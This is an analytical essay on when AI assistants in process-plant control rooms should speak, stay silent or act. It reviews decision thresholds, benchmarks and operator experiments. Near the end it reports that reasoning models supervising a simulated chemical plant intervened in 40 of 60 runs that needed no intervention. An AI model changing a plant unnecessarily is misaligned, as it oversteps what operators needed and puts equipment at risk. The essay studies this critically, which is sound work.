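A wrong cause that fits most of the alarms is the hardest to catch. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions about which sensor readings go with which machine failures. It answered 88 per cent of the test questions correctly, but only 41 to 43 per cent when they altered the questions, for instance by rewording them or shuffling the options. Much of what looked like engineering knowledge depended on the form of the question, and a real alarm flood will not come in a form the model has seen before.

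Checking the text for accuracy doesn't catch every error. Two of the explanations Klymenko read gave 40 seconds as the time a value had been stuck. The number was genuine, so it passed the rules, but it was the time the detectors had taken to decide. An operator in the middle of a flood is unlikely to notice an error like that, but can look at one more instrument. If the message reads "probably the feed pump; check its discharge pressure, which should be near zero", the operator can catch a wrong diagnosis by glancing at another screen. Given only "feed pump failure", the operator may spend several of the eight minutes starting a spare pump that the plant didn't need.

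## Deciding whether to speak or stay silent

Even a correct diagnosis can do harm if it interrupts an operator who is dealing with something more urgent. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in group conversation, too, an agent may know a useful answer and still need to keep quiet, because speaking would break the flow or duplicate somebody else's role. An assistant in a control room therefore needs some way to weigh the value of a message against the harm it might do.

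### Horvitz's threshold

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out an account that researchers still build on. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start a piece of work. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, and then had to act or hold back. Since the user either wants the help or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a value and picks the choice with the higher value on average. Acting is better when the probability exceeds a threshold:

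p* = h ÷ (g + h)

Here g is what the user gains from wanted help and h is what the user loses from unwanted help, each compared with getting no help. If g is three times h, the threshold is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.25.

The threshold for speaking rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because unwanted help does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a lack of help does more harm. An operator in an alarm flood is both absorbed and in a hurry, so whether an assistant should talk more or less during an upset depends on the size of each effect, which the theory alone doesn't determine.

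LookOut could also ask the user a question. A question does less harm than unwanted help but less good than wanted help, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants help is in a middle range. If the user did not answer, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew the question.

Horvitz and Barry's 1995 paper *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* is a closer precedent for a control room. It is about the engineers at NASA's Mission Control who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If an engine malfunctioned during a critical burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or reroute fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, and stopping early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry value a piece of information by its effect on the best decision. If it doesn't change that decision, it is worth nothing,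 however accurate it is. If it does, its value is the improvement in the expected outcome, minus whatever the engineer loses by taking time to read it before acting.

An early version of their software went into service in 1993. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether decisions improved.

### A rule for the control room

For a plant assistant, these ideas reduce to a simple rule. It should speak when

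p × B > C + q × L

where p is the chance that the message is both right and new to the operator, B is the benefit if it is, C is the cost of interrupting, q is the chance that the message is wrong, and L is the average loss that a wrong message causes. The two chances need not add up to one, because a message may be right but already known. In that case it costs an interruption and brings nothing.

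B depends on how much time is left. The tank described earlier trips twelve minutes after its alarm, and takes four minutes to respond once the operator has moved the right valve. Suppose a calm operator needs two minutes to read a message, check it against another instrument and act. The message can prevent the trip only if it appears with at least six minutes left, while the level is at or below 86 per cent. In a flood the same steps might take five minutes, because the operator may not look at the message immediately and has other alarms to deal with while checking it. The message then has to appear with at least nine minutes left, which means by 83 per cent, three minutes after the alarm.

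Once that moment has passed, a message meant to prevent the trip has no benefit, even if the diagnosis is certain. In practice B declines more gradually, because nobody knows these times exactly. A different message may still be worth sending, such as a warning that the inlet valve is about to close, which would let the operator prepare the units upstream.

Suppose the tank is filling, probably because its outlet valve has stuck. The assistant has a message ready: "Outlet valve probably stuck; check whether the next tank is still filling." The figures below are invented and count only minutes of the operator's time. A real plant would also have to count danger and money.

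| | Calm operator | Operator in a flood | Same flood, two minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diagnosis is right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance that it is new, if right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that it is right and new (p) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Minutes saved if so (B) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected benefit (p × B) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Cost of interrupting (C) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
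| Expected cost of a wrong message (q × L) | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Total cost | 1.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Decision | Speak | Stay silent | Speak |

The assistant should tell the operator about the suspected stuck valve when the plant is calm, but not during the alarm flood. During the flood, the operator is less likely to have found the valve already, but the diagnosis is also less reliable, the interruption breaks into more demanding work, and a busy operator is likely to follow a wrong lead for longer before noticing.

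A message has to save more time to be worth sending during a flood. With these figures, the threshold is 4.4 ÷ 0.54, or about eight minutes. The operators at Milford Haven went for hours without learning that the debutaniser was filling, so a message about it would have easily exceeded that threshold.

The last column shows the effect of a short wait. Two more minutes of alarms may distinguish one fault from another, as the fourth alarm did in the earlier example of the feed pump and the cooling water. The wait loses a minute of benefit but removes most of the risk of a wrong message. It works here because it fits within the three minutes the assistant had to spare.

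These numbers have to be estimated. For the Shuttle, Horvitz and Barry had an expert estimate how likely an engine was to fail as the delay grew. LookOut let users skip the calculation and set the thresholds themselves. The chance that a diagnosis is right should probably come from the detector's record on past faults, not from a language model's stated confidence. On the harm of interrupting, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines how process operators use their consoles, looking for live signs that predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. Rough estimates may be good enough if the engineers check whether varying them changes the decision.

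The rule also judges each message separately, so forty messages could each pass and together overwhelm the operator. C therefore has to rise with every recent message. The same idea underlies an attention budget and the cap on questions that *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes for AI agents.

A very large B can also make the calculation misleading. With the flood figures, a message with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 minutes saves ten minutes on average and uses up about eight. By this calculation the assistant should send it, although it will be wrong 99 times in 100. Operators would soon stop reading such messages, so L has to include how much each false alarm reduces their trust in the next message.

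### Between speaking and silence

Instead of speaking or staying silent, the assistant can use a quiet display. In one of its modes, LookOut put a red tick on a small icon, and users who moved the cursor over it saw what the program would have done. Horvitz and Barry's software enlarged the panel for a troubled engine but kept every panel in its usual position, so that engineers always knew where to look. A quiet display takes little attention, but a busy operator may miss it. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 unrequested offers of help from a programming assistant. Users engaged with 53.3 per cent, found 12.1 per cent disruptive, and ignored or missed 34.7 per cent. A quiet display therefore suits messages that can wait or that the assistant is not sure about.

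The assistant can also wait for a pause. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant made 229 unprompted suggestions about their code. The programmers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that came just after they had saved finished work to the project's history. They dismissed 62 per cent of those that came mid-task, for example after they had rejected an edit. They also spent less time interpreting well-timed suggestions than answers they had requested (45 seconds against 101), although people may ask about harder things. The study is small, and programmers can set their own pace, unlike operators. But an operator's work has similar pauses, such as the end of a phone call or the time after a valve change when the operator can only watch.

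An assistant that waits for a pause needs a deadline, because in a bad flood the pause may never come. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a "bounded-silence policy" for chat systems, under which the system may stay silent until a set time and must then make contact if outside rules allow it. That deadline comes from the user's preferences, but in a plant it could come from the time-to-limit. For the tank, the assistant could wait for a pause until the level reached 83 per cent, then apply the rule again and either speak or drop the message.

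*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting assistant that can ask for permission to speak. It shows a raised hand when it has something to say, speaks if someone invites it to, and discards the message after 60 seconds if nobody does. Participants preferred this to an assistant that spoke without asking. On a console, the equivalent might be one line reading "possible cause of high tank level" that the operator can open or ignore. The expiry matters as much as the raised hand, because a message about the state of the plant may be wrong if someone reads it ten minutes later.

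An assistant that answers only when asked, the lowest level of authority described earlier, doesn't interrupt operators, but it misses faults they have no reason to ask about.

The operator may dismiss the message, whichever form it takes. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for service robots, scores backing off after a refusal separately from giving timely warnings and from leaving people alone. A plant assistant also needs to back off when the operator dismisses a message, but it should raise the message again if the facts have changed, as they had when the debutaniser vented for the third time.

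### Aviation precedents

Many airliners already suppress lesser alerts, even accurate ones, during the fast part of take-off until the aircraft is safely climbing. An alert might tempt the crew to stop, which at high speed can be more dangerous than flying with a minor fault that they can deal with a minute later. A compilation of guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) lists suppressing alerts during particular phases of flight among the points to evaluate in an alerting system.

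The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the sterile-cockpit rule in 1981. During taxi, take-off, landing and most other flying below 10,000 feet, it bars airline crews from doing or discussing anything that the safe operation of the aircraft does not require.

The sterile-cockpit rule is easy to apply to plants. During an upset, an assistant should not offer energy-saving tips, maintenance reminders or a draft of the shift report, and a plant can switch all of these off when an alarm flood begins.

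Inhibiting alerts, as aircraft do during take-off, is harder to copy in a plant. A take-off lasts about a minute and the crew knows when it starts and ends, whereas an upset can last for hours and has no such clear boundaries. Aircraft manufacturers also decide in advance which alerts to hold back, as part of a design that the regulator must approve under guidance such as FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010). If a language model decides case by case when to stay silent, there is no comparable set of decisions to approve in advance.

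The nearest equivalents in a plant are short planned sequences, such as lighting a furnace or restarting a compressor. Engineers could list the messages that can wait until such a sequence is over, but the list would need a time limit and exceptions. At Milford Haven, an assistant following an open-ended list might have held back the message about the debutaniser until the compressor was running again.

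Aviation also shows that people may mute a useful warning system if its nuisance alerts go uncorrected. AIN's *FAA Warns about Muting TAWS Aural Alerts* (2023) reports that crashes of jets into terrain have fallen significantly since terrain warning systems arrived in the 1970s. But when pilots fly low on purpose, the spoken alerts become a distraction, and many pilots mute them. The FAA has cautioned against this because a muted system can't warn pilots of terrain they haven't seen. An operator who mutes an AI assistant because it interrupts too often likewise risks missing a warning they need.

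### How well current models time their contributions

The 2026 benchmarks on when to speak test the same decision an assistant faces in a plant upset, whether to speak or stay silent, but in group chats, meetings and video. Most of the models spoke too early or too often. None of the benchmarks is set in a plant, so their scores cannot predict how an assistant would do in a control room.

Wang, Yu and colleagues recruited 89 people for 35 group chats about research or travel plans (*When Should AI Chime In?*, 2026). Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped them, and marked the best moment for each one and the range of moments they would have accepted. The researchers then replayed the chats to 15 models and asked at each turn whether to insert the message. In 19.0 per cent of cases, the models chose a moment that at least one participant had marked as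 best. They inserted the message too early for every participant in 46.4 per cent of cases, and too late for every participant in only 1.0 per cent.

People also find this hard. Outsiders who did the same task live chose an ideal moment to speak 23.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best model configuration. When the models could read the whole chat before choosing, their average rose to 57.8 per cent, so they evidently recognise a good moment more easily in hindsight. In the reasoning that models wrote before speaking, 92.8 per cent of the justifications cited the message's relevance, and 0.14 per cent considered waiting. A plant assistant that spoke whenever it had something relevant to say would talk throughout an alarm flood, because almost everything is relevant then.

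*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on live video with instructions such as "Tell me when the water boils". In 69 of its 1,060 tasks the event never happens, and others include events that only resemble it. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model prompted once a second, scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing but only 10.9 for staying silent, because it kept repeating itself. Human volunteers scored 74.7 for silence. JoyAI-VL, a system built for live interaction, spoke in 89.9 per cent of the videos where nothing called for a response.

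Song and colleagues found that making a model talk less by deleting replies at random did not help, because it removed correct replies along with the repeats. Letting the models see their own earlier replies increased silence in all six open models tested, so they had probably been repeating themselves largely because they could not see what they had already said. Agents that could use tools and reason before each decision also stayed silent more often, and did better still. On a smaller set of tasks, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher overall scores than human volunteers had on the full set, but they took about half a minute per decision. That delay is too long for live video but acceptable for a tank that takes twelve minutes to reach its trip point.

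Reasoning also helped in *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), which tested voice assistants on 1,182 synthetic recordings. Without reasoning, a model called Step-Audio-R1 responded in 94 per cent of the situations that called for a response and in 87 per cent of those that did not. With reasoning, it responded slightly less often when a response was called for (88 per cent) and far less often when it was not (29 per cent).

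Models can also be too quiet. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo et al., 2026) compared 12 models on 533 video tasks, including warning of accidents and correcting people's mistakes. General-purpose models mostly talked too much, while models built to help unprompted often spoke late or not at all. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 46.59 out of 100.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to plant safety, evaluated 13 models on 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 safe ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned before the accident in 93.6 per cent of the dangerous videos, but its first warning came at the right time and named the right danger in only 20.0 per cent, the best result of any model. Models that did better on this second measure also tended to raise more false alarms. Half of the correctly timed first warnings left 1.7 seconds or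 less to act, which would be too late in a plant. The dangerous videos include computer-generated industrial accidents, but the safe ones show only roads, homes and surveillance scenes, so the test doesn't measure false alarms in factories. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Jarvis did much better at holding back, and it runs on a fairly small open model. Oh and colleagues gave it a document and had it follow synthetic discussions in which people misstated facts or asked questions that the document could answer. Ordinary software, not the model, makes the final decision on whether to speak. It lets a message through only if the model has flagged the same problem twice and people still haven't fixed it, and it blocks any claim that the model can't tie to a sentence in the document. Jarvis stayed silent in 97 per cent of the cases where people corrected themselves.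 It stepped in for 91 per cent of the unanswered questions and 77 per cent of the uncorrected errors. In live meetings with 23 people, 85 per cent of its contributions came within two turns of the problem.

A control room could use the same design. Before showing a message about the outlet valve, the software could check whether the operator has already opened that valve's display or started to move it, which would suggest the message is no longer new. It could also calculate from plant data the last moment when the message would be useful, so the language model would not have to judge the timing alone. Plant conditions change during an upset, which makes this harder in one respect than Jarvis's task of working with a document that stays the same throughout a meeting.

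### When operators read silence as reassurance

A serious objection to this restraint is that operators who are used to hearing from an assistant when something is wrong will tend to take its silence to mean that all is well.

Operators who take the assistant's silence to mean that nothing is wrong will often be right. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault that the operator has not noticed. In calm conditions, the assistant reports 90 per cent of such faults and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of other cases. Its silence then lowers the chance of an unnoticed fault to about 1 per cent. In a flood, the same assistant holds back half of its messages, so it reports 45 per cent of faults and gives false alarms in 5 per cent of other cases. Its silence now leaves about a 6 per cent chance of an unnoticed fault. If the assistant has crashed, the chance is still 10 per cent,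 and the operator cannot tell from the screen which of the three situations applies.

If the assistant holds back during an upset, operators therefore learn less from its silence when they most need to know what it means. In Horvitz's terms, failing to help does more harm when the user is relying on the software to speak, which lowers the threshold for speaking.

The assistant can hold back its messages and still show what it is doing. In a cockpit, for example, a label in the alert window shows when the crew has switched off terrain alerts, according to Garmin's *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts*. A simpler low-altitude warning can still appear on certain approaches, even if the main system has failed. Jarvis uses icons to show whether it is idle, listening, thinking or speaking.

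A plant assistant could have a status line in a fixed place on the console, with messages such as "watching, no fault found", "watching, cause unclear", "three messages held" or "no data from the compressor since 10:42". Separate software should control the line, because a frozen assistant can't report its own failure. The ordinary alarm list should also stay in view as a simpler warning that works without the assistant.

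The status line's wording needs care because "No fault found" reassures operators and may be false. "Feed and outlet flows agree" is narrower and easier to check. The assistant's confidence is also harder to show than its activity. If the line reads "cause unclear" for most of every upset, operators will learn to ignore it, and an operator with alarms arriving every few seconds may not look at it anyway. The status line makes it possible for operators to interpret the assistant's silence correctly, but only trials with operators can show whether they do.

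## How advice changes what operators notice and do

Operators still have to notice an assistant's message, understand it and act on it. In an experiment at a simulated formaldehyde plant, volunteers with AI advice reacted about three minutes sooner to two simple faults, but they scored lower on questions about what was happening in the plant. In an alarm flood, the advice made no clear difference.

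### The plant and its three faults

For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They all used the same simulated console, with 80 possible alarms and written procedures on the screen. The screen also had a box with AI advice for 25 of the volunteers, but not for the other 23.

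Two of the faults involve a methanol storage tank, where nitrogen fills the space above the liquid. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen must flow in to maintain the pressure. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can collapse.

In the pressure-control fault, automatic nitrogen control fails and the participant has to set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen-supply fault, the main supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

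The cooling fault is much harder. Cooling control fails in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's product, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant, and must keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute run ends. The fault also sets off an alarm flood.

### How the system forms its advice

The advice comes from a dynamic influence diagram, not a language model. The diagram is a network of probabilities that links the operator's options to flows and pressures, possible faults and their consequences. The researchers built most of it from the plant's physical equations.

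The software finds a fault by looking for readings that do not belong together. For two readings a and b, it calculates:

conflict = log [ P(a) × P(b) ÷ P(a and b) ]

The result is positive when the two readings occur together less often than they would by chance. In an invented example, the nitrogen control is in automatic 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but both occur together only 1 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 4.5, and its logarithm is positive, so something is wrong. The software then adds a possible fault, such as a control failure, to the calculation. If the failure has a 1 per cent chance of being present, and all three occur together 0.9 per cent of the time, the ratio becomes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.009 = 0.05. Its logarithm is negative, which means the fault explains the odd readings.

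To choose an action, the software runs the network forward in ten one-minute steps. For each option, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost (about $1 million for a tank explosion), then recommends the option with the best expected result. For the pressure-control fault, it recommends switching the nitrogen to manual and setting it between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

A second program, trained by trial and error, then suggests an exact figure, such as 5.6. The box shows this figure only if it falls inside the range from the diagram, and otherwise shows just the range. This is an example of a gate, a check outside a model that blocks its output unless set conditions hold.

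The participant sees the probable fault, its possible consequences and a few steps that are shorter than the written procedure. The advice can change as evidence comes in. For example, the nitrogen-supply fault at first looks exactly like the pressure-control fault, so the software attributes the problem to the automatic control, checks again ten seconds later, and only then recommends the backup supply.

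### Faster reactions, but not clearly fewer failures

Reaction time here means the time until the participant switched the affected control to manual, and response time means the time until they made the decisive adjustment, such as switching to the backup supply. The times below are averages in seconds for 21 people in each group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

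| Fault | Reaction without advice | Reaction with advice | p | Response without advice | Response with advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | under 0.01 | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | under 0.01 | 361 | 155 | under 0.01 |
| Cooling (alarm flood) | 190 | 117 | 0.14 | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

Advice clearly shortened reaction time for both tank faults, but it clearly shortened response time only for the nitrogen-supply fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write as if it had shortened response time for both. For the cooling fault, neither time differed significantly and the p-value for overall performance was 1.00, so there was no sign of a benefit.

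The 680 seconds in the last row may not be an improvement. *Managing the unexpected*, a 2025 follow-up from the same project, treats response time in the cooling fault as survival time, meaning how long the participant kept control, up to 1,080 seconds. If the original paper measured it the same way, the group with advice lost control sooner on average.

Some of the gain on the tank faults probably came from earlier detection. The box could name a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group usually had nothing to react to until one did. A plant might get part of the same benefit from a better-placed alarm limit, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of earlier detection from the effect of the advice itself.

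Reacting sooner is useful only if it leads to a better result. *Managing the unexpected* compared people who had on-screen procedures with people who also had the AI box, and found no significant difference in the share who failed for any of the three faults. Nearly everyone coped with the pressure-control fault anyway, so advice could not have helped much there. For the nitrogen-supply fault, however, the consequences were significantly less serious in the group with advice.

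The follow-up covered 92 participants in four groups, and analysed 87 of them. Its authors used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the alarm flood:

| Support at the console | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms not prioritised, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
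| The same, plus AI advice | 0.31 | 0.45 |

AI advice ranks first of the four groups in one model and third in the other. This difference is not very surprising, because the gap between 0.31 and 0.45 is about three people in a group of 21. Both models rank the group without prioritised alarms last, and a direct comparison also found significantly fewer failures with prioritised alarms. For a plant that expects alarm floods, this is better evidence for prioritising alarms than for buying an assistant.

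The two models also predicted failure fairly well. The Bayesian network correctly predicted the outcome of 89.5 per cent of the runs, compared with 72 per cent for predicting success every time, and it identified 78 per cent of the failures. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors. Reaction time, which the advice had improved most, did not help to predict failure in either model.

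Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tried to predict failure while a run was still under way. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of readings, and report 95.8 per cent accuracy in the alarm flood. They identified which of the model's three states meant "about to fail" by comparing its output with the actual outcomes, so the accuracy needs checking on people whose data the model was not trained on. If it is similar for them, an assistant could detect that an operator is losing control and bring in help earlier.

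*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) studies power-grid operators using a neural network that recommends what to do if the grid loses a piece of equipment. It proposes scoring operators on how much they change on the grid and how far equipment remains outside its limits, as well as on the time taken. An operator who quickly accepted a needlessly drastic recommendation would score well on time but badly on the amount of change. The study reports on a single pilot participant, so it provides no evidence yet that the advice helps.

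### What people with advice knew about the plant

Situation awareness is how well a person perceives, understands and predicts the state of the plant. To measure it, the formaldehyde researchers had observers ask participants three questions during each run, without pausing the simulator, and had participants rate their own awareness on a questionnaire afterwards.

The group with advice scored significantly lower on the live questions overall and on two of the three parts, monitoring and intervention. Self-ratings on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between groups. People who follow instructions may feel as well informed as people who work out the problem themselves, which would make self-ratings a poor way to detect the loss.

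The live comparison has a serious flaw, however, because observers did not ask everyone the same questions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, show that observers asked people without advice which alarm they should verify first, and why, but asked people with advice, "What is the AI decision support system about?" The first question also came as early as the second minute for the group with advice, but around the sixth minute for many others, who had had longer to see the upset develop.

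The difference in wording probably does not explain the whole gap. Only the third question, about what participants expected to change after acting, seems to have been the same for both groups. If the three scores follow the order of the questions, the group with advice did significantly worse on this question, which corresponds to the intervention score, but not on the second, which was worded differently for each group. Some loss of awareness therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

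The paper by Abbas and colleagues appears to contradict this, because its abstract and conclusion report increased situation awareness with the AI system. The participants seem to be the same people (the paper gives a total of 47 but lists groups of 23 and 25), and the two measures are the same. But its results section reports lower scores on both the live questions and the questionnaire when participants had advice, and its discussion repeats that awareness was lower.

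The claim that awareness increased may come from a comparison within the group that had advice, where people who followed the suggestions more closely tended to score higher on awareness. That does not show that advice raises awareness, because participants who understand the plant well may also be better at following instructions. In both papers, awareness fell when advice was added to the control room.

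### Less frustration, and perhaps less effort

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also write in their abstract that advice can reduce cognitive workload. Their participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. The overall index did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration did, and it was lower with advice.

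A later analysis, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), looked for physical signs of effort in data from 41 participants. Pupils were significantly smaller in the group with advice, by 5 to 9 per cent (p = 0.0029), while pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so the paper concludes that advice reduced it.

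That is plausible, but pupils also respond to light, and people with advice spent more time looking at a different part of the screen. The analysis also appears to treat each person's three runs as runs by three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Even if smaller pupils do reflect less effort, they don't show which kind of effort fell. The advice may have spared operators a needless search for the right procedure, or it may have stopped them thinking about why the pressure is dropping, which matters if the advice turns out to be wrong.

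### Following advice too readily, or not at all

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. The formaldehyde experiment could not measure it properly because none of the three faults came with deliberately misleading advice, so a participant who blindly accepted every suggestion would have looked like a good operator.

Some findings hint that the risk is real. Eye-tracking showed that people given advice looked more at the suggestions than at the written procedures. Abbas and colleagues also looked closely at six participants. The one with the least industry experience relied only on the AI's advice, while the one with the most preferred the procedures. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but professional operators may well trust such a system less than students do.

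In practice, though, many participants made too little use of good advice. Amazu and colleagues report that several did not notice a suggestion straight away and that some skipped crucial steps in it. Many relied on the on-screen procedures instead, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The advice was mostly a shortened version of the procedure, so in at least some of these cases the two probably did not conflict.

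The trained program also kept changing its recommended cooling setting, abruptly and often, to hold the reactor temperature steady. During the alarm flood, participants had dozens of alarms on the screen and could not keep up with these changes as a computer could, and their settings drifted away from the recommended ones. Abbas and colleagues suggest having the automation make such adjustments with the operator's approval, or leaving them to the operator altogether.

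After their experiment, Amazu and colleagues recommended that an assistant not show its suggestions immediately. Operators would first use their own judgement and open the advice if they could not resolve the problem. This is a reasonable guard against automation bias, since people who have already formed a view have something to compare the advice with. But the experiment did not test this approach, because everyone in the AI group could see the suggestions as soon as they appeared.

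Waiting also uses up time the operator may need. During a flood, the operator in the earlier tank example needs about five minutes to read a message, check it and act. If the message appears at the last useful moment, the operator has no time to work out a separate diagnosis first. It therefore seems sensible for the assistant to keep its diagnosis behind a line the operator can open when there is time to spare, and to show it at once when there is not.

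A fair trial of the two approaches would include some wrong advice and count how often people follow wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones. Delaying the advice could easily make the first error less common and the second more common. The results might also differ for a language model, which can give a fluent reason for a wrong suggestion, whereas the formaldehyde system gave only brief, prepared advice.

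### What a crisis message should contain

The formaldehyde studies compared whole set-ups and did not vary the wording of messages, so there is no measured evidence of which wording works best. Amazu and colleagues recorded where participants went wrong, which supports several points about message content, but the other points are based on judgement.

Suppose the tank from the earlier example has reached 83 per cent, with nine minutes to go before the trip. The assistant thinks that the outlet valve has stuck shut. A full message might look like this:

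| Part, in order | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and time left to act | Tank 4 high level: act within 5 min | Judgement |
| Probable cause | Outlet valve probably stuck shut, though it shows open | Judgement |
| A check | Is tank 5 still filling? | Judgement |
| One action, with its place in the procedure | If not, close the inlet valve (procedure 12, step 3) | Observed: people dropped advice that seemed to conflict with the procedure |
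| Expected result | Level should stop rising within 4 min | Observed: people unsure whether an action had worked tried something else |

The first line gives the time left to act, which is five minutes, because the trip is nine minutes away and the tank needs four minutes to respond. A message that said "trip in 9 min" would be accurate but could lead the operator to wait too long. This line comes first so that an operator who reads nothing else can decide whether to break off from another task.

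Putting the cause and the check before the action partly counters automation bias, because the operator has to look at tank 5 before closing anything. The assistant should drop the word "probably" only after another reading has confirmed the cause.

The names in the assistant's message have to match the display and the procedure exactly. Some participants opened the wrong procedure because they misread an alarm's name, and an assistant that wrote "feed tank" where the screen has "tank 4" would make such mistakes more likely. Naming the procedure step should also help operators see that the advice and the procedure agree. If the advice departs from the procedure, the message ought to state the difference and the reason for it, so that the operator doesn't have to discover the conflict during the upset.

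The assistant should also state how soon to expect the result. Some of the written procedures gave no exact waiting time after an action, and participants under pressure were tempted to act again at once. On a slow process, a second correction made too soon can push the plant too far the other way. An operator who reads "Level should stop rising within 4 min" knows how long to leave the valve alone and when to conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

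Giving one action at a time seems safer than giving a list, since participants skipped steps even in the shortened advice. The assistant can show the next step once the plant data confirm the last one. For settings that need constant adjustment, a range an operator can hold is more useful than an exact figure that changes every few seconds.

Telling operators to ignore all alarms but one is unlikely to work. During the cooling fault in the experiment, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them managed it. An assistant might do better to say which other alarms result from the same fault, so that the operator has a reason to leave them. This suggestion is a judgement, and the experiment did not test such a message.

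The example is roughly 40 words long and takes about ten seconds to read. At the alarm rate of the last eleven minutes at Milford Haven, about four new alarms would arrive in that time. When very little time is left, the assistant should therefore cut the main message to the equipment, the action and the deadline, such as "Tank 4: close inlet valve now." The cause and the check can go underneath for anyone who has time to read them. The shorter message loses most of the protection against a wrong diagnosis, so the assistant should use it only for actions that would do little harm if the diagnosis were wrong.

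The position of the advice on the screen also matters. The advice box had a fixed place and its button blinked whenever the suggestion changed, but several people missed suggestions and many forgot to press the button. Blinking is a weak signal on a console where alarms also blink. A distinct sound or a colleague's voice might work better, but either would interrupt the operator more, so a plant should reserve them for the few urgent messages.

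## When to intervene in the process and when to leave it alone

An assistant that is allowed to change set points has to judge whether the plant would recover without its help, because a needless change affects the plant directly, while an operator can ignore a needless message. Khalid Alhazmi, a researcher at the chemical company SABIC, tested this judgment in language models in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026). The models supervised a simulated chemical plant and intervened in 40 of 60 runs that needed no intervention.

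### The Tennessee Eastman plant

The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated benchmark that Kim used to test diagnosis. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993. Gases react in a reactor and give off heat. A condenser cools the mixture that comes out, and a separator splits the liquid from the remaining gas. A compressor returns the gas to the reactor, and the liquid goes to a stripper, a column that removes dissolved reactants before the product leaves at the bottom.

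The returning gas makes the plant hard to run because it keeps carrying the effects of a feed change back to the reactor, which slowly shifts the levels downstream. Without its controllers, the plant does not settle. It trips if the reactor's pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or its temperature exceeds 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper becomes too full or too empty.

Ricker's 1996 scheme for controlling this plant uses basic loops to hold flows, pressures, temperatures and levels at their set points. Composition trims adjust the feeds to keep the reactants in the right proportion, and overrides cut production when the reactor pressure nears its limit. Here, "basic control" means the loops alone, and "full conventional control" means the loops with the trims and overrides.

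The trims and overrides were off at the start of the models' runs, but a model could switch them on. Alhazmi justifies this by saying that in real plants, composition analysers are often out of service and advanced loops are often left in manual. The experiment fits a plant where loops have been left in manual, but it fits one with a broken analyser less well, because switching on the trims would not help there.

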